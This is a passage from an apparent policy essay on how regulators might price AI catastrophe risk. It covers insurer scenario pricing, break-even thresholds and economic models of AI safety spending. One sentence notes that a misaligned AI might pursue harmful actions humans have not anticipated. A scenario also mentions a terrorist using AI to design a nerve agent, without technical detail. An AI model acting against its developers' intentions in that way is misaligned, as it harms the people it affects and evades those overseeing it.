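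Fraas and colleagues conclude that health becomes less prominent in any evaluation of the policy. This seems right as a description of the document, but they don't show that the missing figure changed the decision. Officials may have already chosen a weaker rule, then left out a number that would have embarrassed them. Fraas and colleagues themselves say that administrations of both parties have issued favoured rules without adequate analysis. Unquantified benefits can also carry weight. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's reporting rule survived in court with its main benefit described in words.

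The turbine rule better supports a narrower claim, that an agency can cite uncertainty as a reason to publish no estimates even when it has usable ones. The agency did this although its scientific advisers had approved its methods in past years. If uncertainty is a good enough reason for air pollution, which has decades of health studies behind it, officials could use it against almost any estimate of AI risk. The costs of an AI rule would remain in the analysis because compliance spending is easier to count. Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress have one of its own agencies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, estimate the effects of major rules. That estimate would be available even if the regulator left out its own.

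A published probability does not guarantee action, though. In *Public policy towards catastrophe*, Posner (2008) notes that before New Orleans flooded in 2005, the Army Corps of Engineers had put the annual chance of such a flood at 0.33%, or almost 10% over thirty years.

### Writing the scenario and pricing it

None of these arguments tells an agency where to get the probability. The most detailed answer for AI is *Dark Speculation* by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025). Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studies drug and financial regulation, and the proposal borrows from insurance. Its premise is that one group should imagine the catastrophe and another should estimate how likely and how costly it would be:

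1. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a specific scenario as a chain of events. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride in.
2. Underwriters, the people at insurance companies who assess risks, estimate the probability of the scenario over a given period and the loss if it happens.
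3. The agency combines their answers with estimates for catastrophes that have already occurred, and publishes the scenario and the numbers.
4. It writes another scenario and repeats the process.

The expected annual loss from each scenario is *λ* × *ξ*, where *λ* is the expected number of events per year and *ξ* is the average loss per event. An event expected once in 1,000 years that would cause a $50 billion loss adds $50 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues also calculate that an analyst who skips the exercise, but has probability *π* of thinking of a scenario anyway, underestimates its expected annual loss by (1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ* on average. If *π* is 0.2, the average underestimate in this example is $40 million a year.

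This result is less impressive than it looks, because it measures her error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues concede that without an actual catastrophe there is "no reality check", so their model assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently guessed too high, more rounds would not correct them. Carpenter and colleagues do consider overly anxious underwriters, and hope that keeping the two groups apart will let sceptical underwriters assign a very low frequency to a dramatic story.

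A scenario's details help an underwriter estimate damage, but the probability of a nerve agent attack on those particular trains on that particular morning is almost zero. A regulator needs the probability of the whole class of similar attacks, and that class must not overlap with the others the regulator counts.

The method could, however, supply the change in probability that a benefit estimate requires. *Dark Speculation* includes scenarios in which someone could have intervened. In the subway case, a monitoring system might detect the terrorist's questions to the AI model and prompt security agencies to check laboratories. An agency could have underwriters price the scenario with and without a rule requiring such monitoring. If the rule cut the frequency of the $50 billion event from once in 1,000 years to once in 2,000, it would be worth $25 million a year for that scenario. Carpenter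 and colleagues have not yet had any AI scenario priced, so nobody knows how closely underwriters would agree.

### A terrorism exercise for AI

The US government already runs half of this procedure. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying the program's annual "data call" for severe AI scenarios. The Treasury has run the call 11 times. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The whole program costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

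The US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) has insurers imagine that terrorists blow up a cargo jet over a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. The form specifies the size of the explosion, the share of each building destroyed and the hours until cloud service returns. Insurers report their total projected loss and how it would be split among policyholders, themselves, their reinsurers and the government.

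The scenario worksheet yields a loss but no probability of the attack, whereas *Dark Speculation* would yield both. A similar worksheet for AI would therefore supply only the *L* in the expected-benefit formula, and only part of that, because insurers count only the losses their policies cover. In the Ashburn scenario, deaths are counted as workers' compensation claims rather than at the value of a statistical life, and the Treasury excludes legal liability and regulatory fines.

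In the 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. An exercise that records only losses can't do this, because the least plausible scenario may have the largest loss and the table wouldn't show how unlikely it is. The government would have to add a question about likelihood, as the earlier paper proposes.

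### Catastrophes nobody has imagined

Underwriters can price only the scenarios that someone gives them. *Dark Speculation* accepts this and divides events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has yet thought of. Each new scenario moves something from the third group to the second. The agency's published total covers only the first two groups, and Carpenter and colleagues leave the third unmeasured. They defend this by arguing that even a biased set of scenarios is better than none if it keeps gaining new ones.

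That is a fair answer to anyone who would otherwise use only past events and put the risk at zero because there has been no AI catastrophe. But it does not show that the remainder is small. Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the remainder. They add that a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might favour harmful actions that humans have not imagined and are not watching for. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, which would make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

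If the individual estimates are not too high, an agency could treat the published total as a lower bound on the expected loss without a rule. But a lower bound on that loss does not show how much of it a rule would prevent.

### Insurance without claims data

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. According to the 2026 essay, however, an AI-assisted cyberattack or bioweapon would cause kinds of damage that insurers already study in other settings. This is persuasive for the size of losses, because a power cut costs much the same whether a human or an AI system caused it. But knowing that cost doesn't help an underwriter judge how often AI systems will cause power cuts.

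Carpenter and colleagues also note that people considered terrorism uninsurable in autumn 2001, and that a thriving market now exists. But the government pays most of the losses above a certain threshold, so the market's success doesn't prove that insurers can price the worst attacks. Cyber insurance had less government support. According to Lawfare, a 2002 California law made companies report breaches of personal information, the victims sued, and insurers began to cover the legal costs. Reporting rules for AI might likewise create a record of claims, but mostly for incidents smaller and more frequent than catastrophes.

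If companies did buy cover for an AI catastrophe, its price would combine the probability and the size of the loss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high yield but lose their value if a defined disaster occurs. Suppose a one-year bond would lose everything in such a disaster, and investors demanded a yield 4 percentage points higher than that of a safe bond. They would do roughly as well as with the safe bond if the probability of disaster were 4%. Since they also want compensation for taking the risk, they probably think the probability is lower.

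Such prices can also mislead in the other direction. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, acknowledges cases in which insurers charged too little to gain market share. He favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few major AI developers for catastrophic risks, and he expects it would not form unless the government made developers buy insurance. In an earlier proposal for a state-run scheme with risk-based prices, Trout (2024) concedes that even governments could not pay out after an existential catastrophe. No insurer could either, so premiums would not reflect the probability of human extinction. Underwriters could still estimate it, but with no money at stake and no relevant claims data, they would have no obvious advantage over other forecasters.

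## The case that a break-even probability is enough

An agency that can't estimate how far a rule would reduce the chance of a catastrophe can still work out how far the rule would have to reduce it. This method is called break-even analysis, or threshold analysis. The analyst sets the benefits equal to the costs and solves for the unknown quantity. If *C* is the annual cost of the rule and *L* is the loss from the catastrophe, then

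*break-even change in annual probability* = *C* ÷ *L*

The official judges only whether the rule is likely to change the probability of catastrophe by more than the break-even amount. Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% might both think that it is, and could then support the same rule without settling their disagreement.

### What the circulars ask for

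The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force, directs agencies to do a threshold analysis when the effects they can't quantify are likely to be important. This means asking "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule's net benefits fall to zero.

In the 2023 version, since withdrawn, the Office of Management and Budget made the analysis optional but said more about how to do it. A new passage covered catastrophic events for which an agency can estimate the damage but not how much a rule would change the probability. The agency could then show how much the rule would need to reduce the probability for its benefits to exceed its costs. Nothing in the 2003 version prevents an agency from doing the same, and homeland security regulators did so for years while it applied.

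The office also explained how to handle two unknowns. In its example, a pollution rule costs $200 million a year and saves lives worth $190 million. It also reduces illnesses that keep 100,000 people at home for an average of two days a year, but the number of days it prevents and the value of each day are unknown. The rule would break even if it prevented all of those lost days and each was worth $50, or if it prevented a tenth of them and each was worth $500. An analyst can plot every such combination as a curve, and the official then decides which side of the curve the rule is probably on.

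### Two thresholds for an AI rule

Suppose that an AI rule costs $10 billion a year and that the agency values a statistical life at $10 million. The rule guards against an event that would kill one million Americans, a loss of $10 trillion. Dividing the cost by the loss gives 1 in 1,000, so the rule breaks even if it cuts the annual probability of the event by that much. If the event would kill all 340 million Americans, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion and the threshold falls to about 3 in a million. In both cases, the rule has to save 1,000 statistical lives a year to break even.

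The change in probability also involves two unknowns, because it is the baseline probability multiplied by the share of the risk that the rule removes. The table shows the share that the rule would have to remove to break even.

| Annual probability without the rule | Event killing 1 million | Event killing 340 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | cannot break even | 3% |
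| 0.001% | cannot break even | 29% |

Someone who thinks the smaller event has a 0.01% chance each year should reject the rule however well it works, unless it has other benefits. For the larger event, the same person should accept the rule if it removes just 3% of the risk.

The threshold for the larger event is much less reliable, however, because the value of a statistical life is a poor guide to the loss. The Office of Management and Budget wrote in the 2023 circular that this value has no application to "very large reductions in individual risks". The warning does not strictly rule out the calculation at the threshold, because a reduction of 3 in a million is small. Each American would in effect pay about $29 a year for it. But the warning means that $3.4 quadrillion is not what the country would pay to avoid certain extinction.

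Even for the small reduction, the value comes from studies of people facing ordinary dangers such as workplace accidents. It leaves out future generations and any extra aversion to everyone dying together, so the true threshold could be lower than 3 in a million, but nobody has the measurements to say how much lower.

### Terrorism rules after 2001

US homeland security rules are the closest precedent for using break-even analysis on rare disasters. Analysts usually divided the damage from a past or imagined attack by the rule's annual cost, then reported how often the rule would have to prevent such an attack to break even.

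*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) collects many of these analyses. In 2013 the Coast Guard proposed electronic readers for port workers' identity cards, at a cost of $26.5 million a year. The average attack it considered would do about $3.5 billion of damage, so the readers would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack every 130.9 years. To do that, they would have to cut the annual probability of an attack by about 0.8 percentage points.

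A 2011 proposal to control sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that terrorists can make into bombs, had a more demanding threshold. The Department of Homeland Security based the loss on the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. It valued each life at $6 million, added the cost of replacing the building and other direct expenses, and arrived at $1.35 billion. The rule would cost $95.5 million a year, so to break even it had to prevent one such bombing every 14.1 years. At $10 million a life, the interval would have been about 21 years. By 2011, the United States had gone 16 years without another ammonium nitrate attack on that scale. On the historical record alone, a rule that stopped every such attack would have fallen slightly short of breaking even at $6 million a life. The department could still have argued that the threat had grown, and the threshold at least showed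 how frequent attacks would have to be for the rule to break even.

The department's analysis of REAL ID, a 2005 law that set minimum standards for driver's licences, is harder to interpret. A critic from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified to the Senate that the proposed rule would have net benefits if it lowered the annual probability of a $63.9 billion attack by 3.6%. Including longer-term damage reduced the figure to 0.61%. These must be percentage points, because a cut of 3.6 points is worth $2.3 billion a year, which over ten years matches the department's early cost estimate of about $23 billion. But a reader could easily take 3.6% to mean a small fraction of the existing risk. If the baseline probability were 5% a year, removing 3.6% of it would be worth only about $115 million a year. An AI agency that published a threshold would have to make clear whether it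 meant percentage points or a share of the existing risk.

The critic complained that the department was left to "imagine" the rates of protection that would justify the rule. The costs were also disputed. The ACLU's *Fuzzy Math and the Real Cost of Real ID* (2008) recounts that the department reduced its estimate to $9.9 billion in the final rule, which the ACLU considered a radical understatement. If nothing else had changed, the lower estimate would have cut the 3.6-point threshold to about 1.5 points. Break-even analysis removes the need to estimate one quantity, but an error in any of the others still moves the threshold. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the department still found the final rule's benefits hard to quantify and again offered a break-even analysis, this time for an attack like that of September 2001.

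Willis and LaTourrette (2008), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis*, did use a numerical estimate of the threat. They studied a rule on the documents people must show when entering the United States by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. They estimated the average annual loss from terrorism using a commercial model built by Risk Management Solutions, a company that models disasters for insurers. They then calculated the "critical risk reduction", the share of that loss the rule would have to prevent to be worth its cost. For example, if estimated losses are $5 billion a year and a rule costs $250 million a year, the rule has to reduce the risk by 5%. If the true losses are only half as large, it has to reduce the risk by 10%.

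Officials may find it easier to judge a percentage reduction in risk than an absolute one, because they can compare it with what similar measures have achieved. But the break-even percentage depends on the model's baseline, and no comparable commercial model exists for AI catastrophes. The percentage also depends on how the analyst values deaths. In the department's analysis of the land-border rule, deaths made up between half and two-thirds of the damage, using a value per death similar to the Environmental Protection Agency's.

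Stewart and Mueller (2012), an engineer and a political scientist who study security spending, argue that evaluating homeland security measures requires numerical estimates of threat probabilities, losses, costs and risk reductions. They found that hardened cockpit doors are very cost-effective, while putting federal air marshals on flights is not. Because both measures guard against hijackings, an official could tell which gave more protection per dollar without knowing how likely a hijacking attempt was. But she would need that probability to decide whether the air marshals were worth their cost. Two AI rules aimed at the same catastrophe could be ranked similarly, if someone could estimate the share of the risk each would remove.

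### Sunstein's defence

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, when agencies sent it many break-even analyses. He thinks break-even analysis is most useful when an agency knows a lower or upper bound on the benefits. If a rule costs $200 million and its benefits are at least $200 million, the agency can go ahead without knowing exactly how large they are.

If there are no bounds, he suggests comparing the unknown benefit with one agencies have already valued. For instance, the value of a statistical life could be a ceiling for the value of avoiding an injury. This helps with benefits that are hard to price, but it does little for an AI rule, where the main problem is estimating the probability of catastrophe.

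Otherwise, Sunstein would have the agency publish a conditional justification, which states what would have to be true for the benefits to exceed the costs. This may not settle the decision, but it lets other people challenge the assumptions and lets the agency revisit them when it has more information. For an AI rule, the agency might write that a testing requirement is worthwhile if it prevents one event of a given size every thousand years, and then explain how the tests would do so.

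A rule against prison rape shows what Sunstein expects from that explanation. The rule cost about $470 million a year, and the Department of Justice calculated that it would break even if it prevented 1,671 people a year from becoming victims, less than 1% of the total. Sunstein approves of the calculation but thinks the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least that many. The fact that a rule needs to prevent only a small percentage of cases isn't evidence that it will. The department knew roughly how many victims there were, but an agency regulating AI would know less about its baseline.

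Sunstein also warns against dividing costs into very small units. In a rule on wheelchair access, the Department of Justice reported that some of the required changes to toilets would break even if users valued them at just under 5 cents a visit. The net cost was $32.6 million a year, but the amount per visit sounds trivial. Similarly, the $10 billion AI rule would cost about 8 cents per American per day, and expressing its break-even probability as 3 in a million makes that threshold look just as easy to meet.

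He is least confident about financial crises, which resemble AI catastrophes more closely than his other examples do. He imagines a rule that costs between $300 million and $5 billion and reduces the risk of a financial meltdown. Estimates of the damage from a meltdown run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. With the highest cost and the smallest loss, the rule would have to cut the probability by 1 in 30 to break even, which he says "seems both high and speculative". With the lowest cost and the largest loss, the required cut is 1 in 170,000. The first threshold is more than 5,000 times the second, so an official who accepted both ends of the range would learn very little from the analysis.

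In such cases, Sunstein concedes, break-even analysis may be impossible. An agency that regulates to prevent a financial crisis or a terrorist attack with no idea how much its rule would help is "essentially opting for precaution, relying on a hunch, or stating the conclusion". But he does not think the agency should automatically refrain from acting. If the benefits could be very large, he considers a presumption against regulation arbitrary, and he points out that people reasonably buy insurance without knowing the odds. He hopes such cases are very rare, but they could be the norm for AI rules.

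### Farber's criticism

In *Breaking Bad*, a reply to Sunstein, the Berkeley law professor Daniel Farber (2014) doubts that agencies can find reliable bounds. He points out that they turn to break-even analysis because they know too little to make a best estimate, so it may be too optimistic to assume that they know the highest and lowest plausible values. Agencies have often failed to foresee disasters at all, and his examples include the use of airliners as weapons and the tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns.

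Farber suspects that most of the errors would make risks look smaller. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to ignore the danger, and their colleagues may discourage dissent. OIRA could make this worse, since much of its work is restraining agencies it considers overzealous. These tendencies are plausible, but Farber doesn't show that they distorted any particular break-even analysis. He also notes that officials who favour regulation tend to find evidence for their view, so an AI safety agency might overstate the risks instead.

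Unlikely but very large effects are a more serious problem. The $10 billion AI rule has to cut the probability of the million-death event by 1 in 1,000 to break even. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rule does nothing and a 10% chance that it cuts the probability by 1 in 50. The average cut is then 1 in 500, twice what the rule needs, but an official who asks whether the rule will probably meet the threshold will reject it. She should compare the threshold with the average instead, but to do that she has to assign probabilities to the rule's possible effects, which break-even analysis was supposed to make unnecessary.

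Farber also worries that agencies will treat the choice as one between the proposed rule and nothing. When the prison rape standards passed their threshold easily, several commenters urged the Department of Justice to strengthen them. The department declined, and Farber thinks break-even analysis made it easier to do so. Suppose the $10 billion AI rule is a licensing scheme and a testing requirement would cost only $1 billion. Testing breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and licensing if it cuts it by 1 in 1,000. Licensing could pass its threshold and still be the worse choice, because it has to cut the probability by 9 in 10,000 more than testing does to justify the extra $9 billion. An agency can avoid this mistake by calculating a threshold for each additional step, but it then has to judge the difference between two effects it can't estimate.

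Farber's broadest complaint is that Sunstein has no evidence that the method improves decisions. Sunstein cites no experiments comparing it with other methods and no follow-up studies of whether the benefits exceeded the thresholds. Farber suggests that surveys of outside experts or written scenarios might work better, though he has no such evidence for them either and describes his conclusions as tentative. Richard Revesz, who headed OIRA when it issued the 2023 circular, also replied to Sunstein, in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014). He welcomed break-even analysis as long as it didn't take attention and money away from quantifying benefits. For AI, that would mean that the agency keeps studying how well safety measures work even after it has published its threshold.

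### When a bound settles the question

Break-even analysis still requires officials to make a judgment about the probability of catastrophe, but that judgment can be much easier. An official who can't estimate how much a rule reduces the probability has to decide only whether the reduction is more than 1 in 1,000. How much easier this is depends on where the threshold lies in relation to what people already agree on.

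An upper bound on the baseline probability can be enough to reject a rule. Suppose a moratorium on training new AI models would cost $500 billion a year in forgone benefits, and its only purpose is to prevent the million-death event. To break even, it would have to cut the annual probability of that event by 5 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the baseline is below 5% a year should oppose the moratorium, however well it would work, because even removing the risk completely would not justify the cost. But they need to check that it wouldn't also prevent larger catastrophes, since these would add to its benefits.

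Supporters of a rule need a lower bound on its effectiveness as well as on the baseline probability of catastrophe. Even if everyone agrees that the annual probability is at least 1%, the $10 billion rule still has to remove a tenth of the risk to break even. That remains true if the lower bound on the probability comes from an economic model, such as the one Charles Jones uses for AI safety spending. For AI, there is less evidence about a rule's effectiveness than about the baseline.

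Cheap rules are the easiest to defend. A reporting requirement that cost $10 million a year would only need to cut the annual probability of the million-death event by 1 in a million. Someone who put the baseline at 0.1% a year would support the requirement if it removed a thousandth of that risk, which it might well do by giving the government early warning of a dangerous model. The $10 billion rule is harder to defend because its threshold falls within the range that people dispute. They can then use break-even analysis to identify what they disagree about, but not to settle who is right. *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, makes the related point that political officials make the final decision in any case, and asks how analysts can help them.

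A break-even threshold applies to a rule's net effect, so even when the threshold is very low, an argument that the rule might help isn't enough. Suppose a rule requiring safety tests has to reduce the probability of extinction by 3 in a million to break even. The tests would prevent some accidents and cut the probability by 10 in a million, but the delay they caused would let a less careful developer take the lead and raise it by 8 in a million. The net cut would be 2 in a million, and the rule would miss the threshold. If the delay raised the probability by 12 in a million, the rule would make extinction more likely. An official who counts such small benefits can't assume that equally small harms are absent, so she needs some reason to believe that the rule reduces the risk on balance.

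## Economic models of AI safety spending and the probabilities they assume

Break-even analysis starts from the cost of a rule and calculates the smallest cut in risk that would justify it. Some researchers instead assume a probability of catastrophe and calculate how much a country should spend to lower it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025), a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, concludes that spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year makes sense under most of the assumptions he tries, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026) in an article for Stanford's business school. Charles Jones is now on leave at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the paper before the move, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.

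Jones begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, so he relies mainly on the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next two decades, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. This would be the right budget only if the money removed the whole risk, so he builds a model that includes how effectively spending reduces it.

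### Three factors

Jones imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The catastrophe either happens at the end of a period of about ten years or never happens. She should keep spending until the last dollar would bring her as much benefit from consumption as from a better chance of survival. Jones rearranges this condition into a short formula:

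*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income she spends on reducing the risk, and *η* is the effectiveness of that spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *δ* is the remaining probability of extinction, and *V* is the value of her future life as a multiple of a year's consumption.

For a rough estimate, Jones uses what he considers low values. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times average US consumption of $56,000. He takes a 1% risk over two decades as a reasonable benchmark, citing surveys in which AI researchers gave higher figures. He sets effectiveness at 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which implies spending slightly under 1.8% of GDP.

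The evidence for these three numbers is very uneven. Economists have estimated the value of a statistical life many times from wages and purchases. The 1% is a cautious reading of expert opinion. Jones supports the effectiveness figure only by saying that it "seems plausible". In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8% was "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

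### Calibration and results

The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness figure with a curve:

*δ(x)* = (1 − *φ*) × *δ₀* + *φ* × *δ₀* × *e*^(−*αx*)

With no spending, the risk is *δ₀*. Spending can remove a share *φ* of it, and *α* determines how quickly the risk falls as spending, *x*, rises. In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1%, spending can remove half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

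Jones also lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million, because a typical 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years. He discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes that a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. These are his results when he changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year |
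|---|---|
| None (baseline, 1% risk) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

The baseline result is almost nine times the rough answer of 1.8% because it depends on a more optimistic view of how effective the spending is. At the baseline optimum, effectiveness (*η*) is 0.275, more than 27 times the rough figure, while the risk and the value of life are both lower than in the rough calculation.

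Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Jones also runs 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that can be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he raises the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP.

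The simulations still depend on a probability, since drawing the risk evenly between 0% and 2% assumes an average risk of 1%. A government that doesn't know which simulation is true also has to choose one budget for all of them, and the best single budget may not be 8.1%, the average of the separate optima.

These figures come from the March 2025 version, and Jones presented the same calibration and results in August. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones changes the timing of the risk from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two" but keeps the conclusion about 1% of GDP.

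### The lowest risk that justifies spending

Jones's equations also imply a minimum risk, below which the typical person should spend nothing. This happens when even the first dollar is worth more to her as consumption, which is the case if

*α* × *φ* × *δ₀* × *βV* < 1

where *β* is the discount factor. At the baseline, *α* is 6.93, *φ* is 0.5 and the discounted value of life, *βV*, is 122 years of consumption. The condition then holds for any risk below 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), which is 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. Jones does not publish this floor, which comes from putting his March 2025 values into his condition. He does point out that a risk of 0.1% would make optimal spending zero.

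Optimal spending rises steeply once the risk exceeds the floor. Under the same equations, it reaches 1% of GDP at a risk of about 0.26% and 2.7% of GDP at a risk of 0.3%. Someone who accepts the rest of the model therefore needs a point estimate of the risk to choose between spending 8% and 16% of GDP, but only needs to believe that the risk is at least about 0.3% to conclude that the country should spend at least 1%.

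The floor rises if the money is less effective:

| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Lowest risk that justifies any spending |
|---|---|
| 50% (baseline) | 0.24% |
| 20% | 0.73% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.2% |

In the third row, Jones's benchmark risk of 1% no longer justifies any spending. If a life is valued at $5 million, the minimum baseline risk that justifies spending doubles to 0.47%. Counting future people, as in the last row of his results, lowers it to below 0.1%. The case for safety spending therefore requires a baseline probability well above zero and an assumption about effectiveness.

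### A problem with the units

A simple check suggests that the true floor is higher. At the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American but costs each about $85,000. The model's optimal spending is even larger, at 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP. Yet Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 60% of one year's GDP.

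The cause seems to be that the equations measure income in two different units. Jones uses ten years' GDP as the unit when he calculates how much risk the spending removes, but a single year's consumption when he values a life. The model therefore compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one. Using the same unit throughout multiplies the baseline floor by ten, to about 2.4%, so a 1% risk would justify no spending. In the rough formula, 1.8% would be a share of one year's GDP, or about 0.18% a year over a decade.

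*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) and Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* both comment on Jones's model without raising this problem, so the correction is best treated as provisional. It mainly shows how much the answer depends on the share of removable risk that spending would remove, which is the number with the least evidence behind it. It doesn't show that safety spending is wasteful. Someone might reasonably expect a year's US GDP, about $29 trillion, to remove far more than half of the removable risk, and if it removed 99.9%, the corrected floor would be back at 0.24%.

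### A package of programmes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cost a list of programmes instead of using a curve of this kind. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the chance over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

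They estimate that a package of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points and calculate the benefit in four steps:

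1. At least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 statistical lives.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

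With their own best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefit is more than five times the cost.

This calculation requires only that the package reduce the probability of catastrophe by some minimum amount. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600, over the decade. That is about 3% of the baseline risk they take from Ord. If Ord's estimates were ten times too high, the package would have to remove about a third of the risk to break even. Shulman and Thornley therefore have some reason to say that their estimates need not be accurate, and that the risks often need only "exceed some low value".

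But they support the 0.1-point reduction mainly with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and they judge that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The thought experiment makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

The total is also a poor guide to the value of AI spending. Of the roughly $320 billion that they itemise, at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented outbreaks as damaging as Covid-19. One estimate put that pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Historical outbreaks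 can be used to estimate roughly how often such pandemics occur. Spending on AI has no comparable support, although by the same arithmetic $10 billion would break even if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

### Whether to build the technology at all

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider the larger decision of whether to hand control to AI at all. They compare a world that never does with one in which AI takes over the economy and either makes people far richer or kills them. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year in the first world and might grow by 30% a year in the second. They calculate the probability of immediate extinction at which the two worlds are equally good.

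How much extinction risk people should accept to build the technology depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (log utility), they should accept up to a 45% chance of extinction. Under a more risk-averse assumption, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, they should accept no more than about 1 in 100,000. Both figures use a 3% discount rate. Someone who puts the risk anywhere between 1% and 20% would build the technology under the first assumption and refuse under the second, so a better estimate of the probability might not change the decision.

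The stricter threshold also depends on the starting level of consumption, which Growiec and Prettner measure as a multiple of subsistence, the level below which a person dies. Their results imply a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence. For an average American, that would put subsistence at roughly a dollar a year. At that multiple, life is already almost as good as it can get, so very rapid growth isn't worth even a tiny risk. If people started at 100 times subsistence, the same equations would allow a risk of about 0.5%.

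Growiec and Prettner also ask how much people would pay to remove the risk. With log utility, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The same formula gives about 19% for a 1% chance, so this result depends on a specific probability. Anyone who accepts the threshold of 1 in 100,000 needs only a lower bound above it.

Neither result shows how much to spend on AI safety. The 87.5% is the price of removing the risk completely, and the calculation doesn't include how much risk any actual spending would remove. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world underinvests colossally in safety research, citing an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. They may be right, but their model shows only that safety would be valuable if spending could achieve it.

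### What the money would buy

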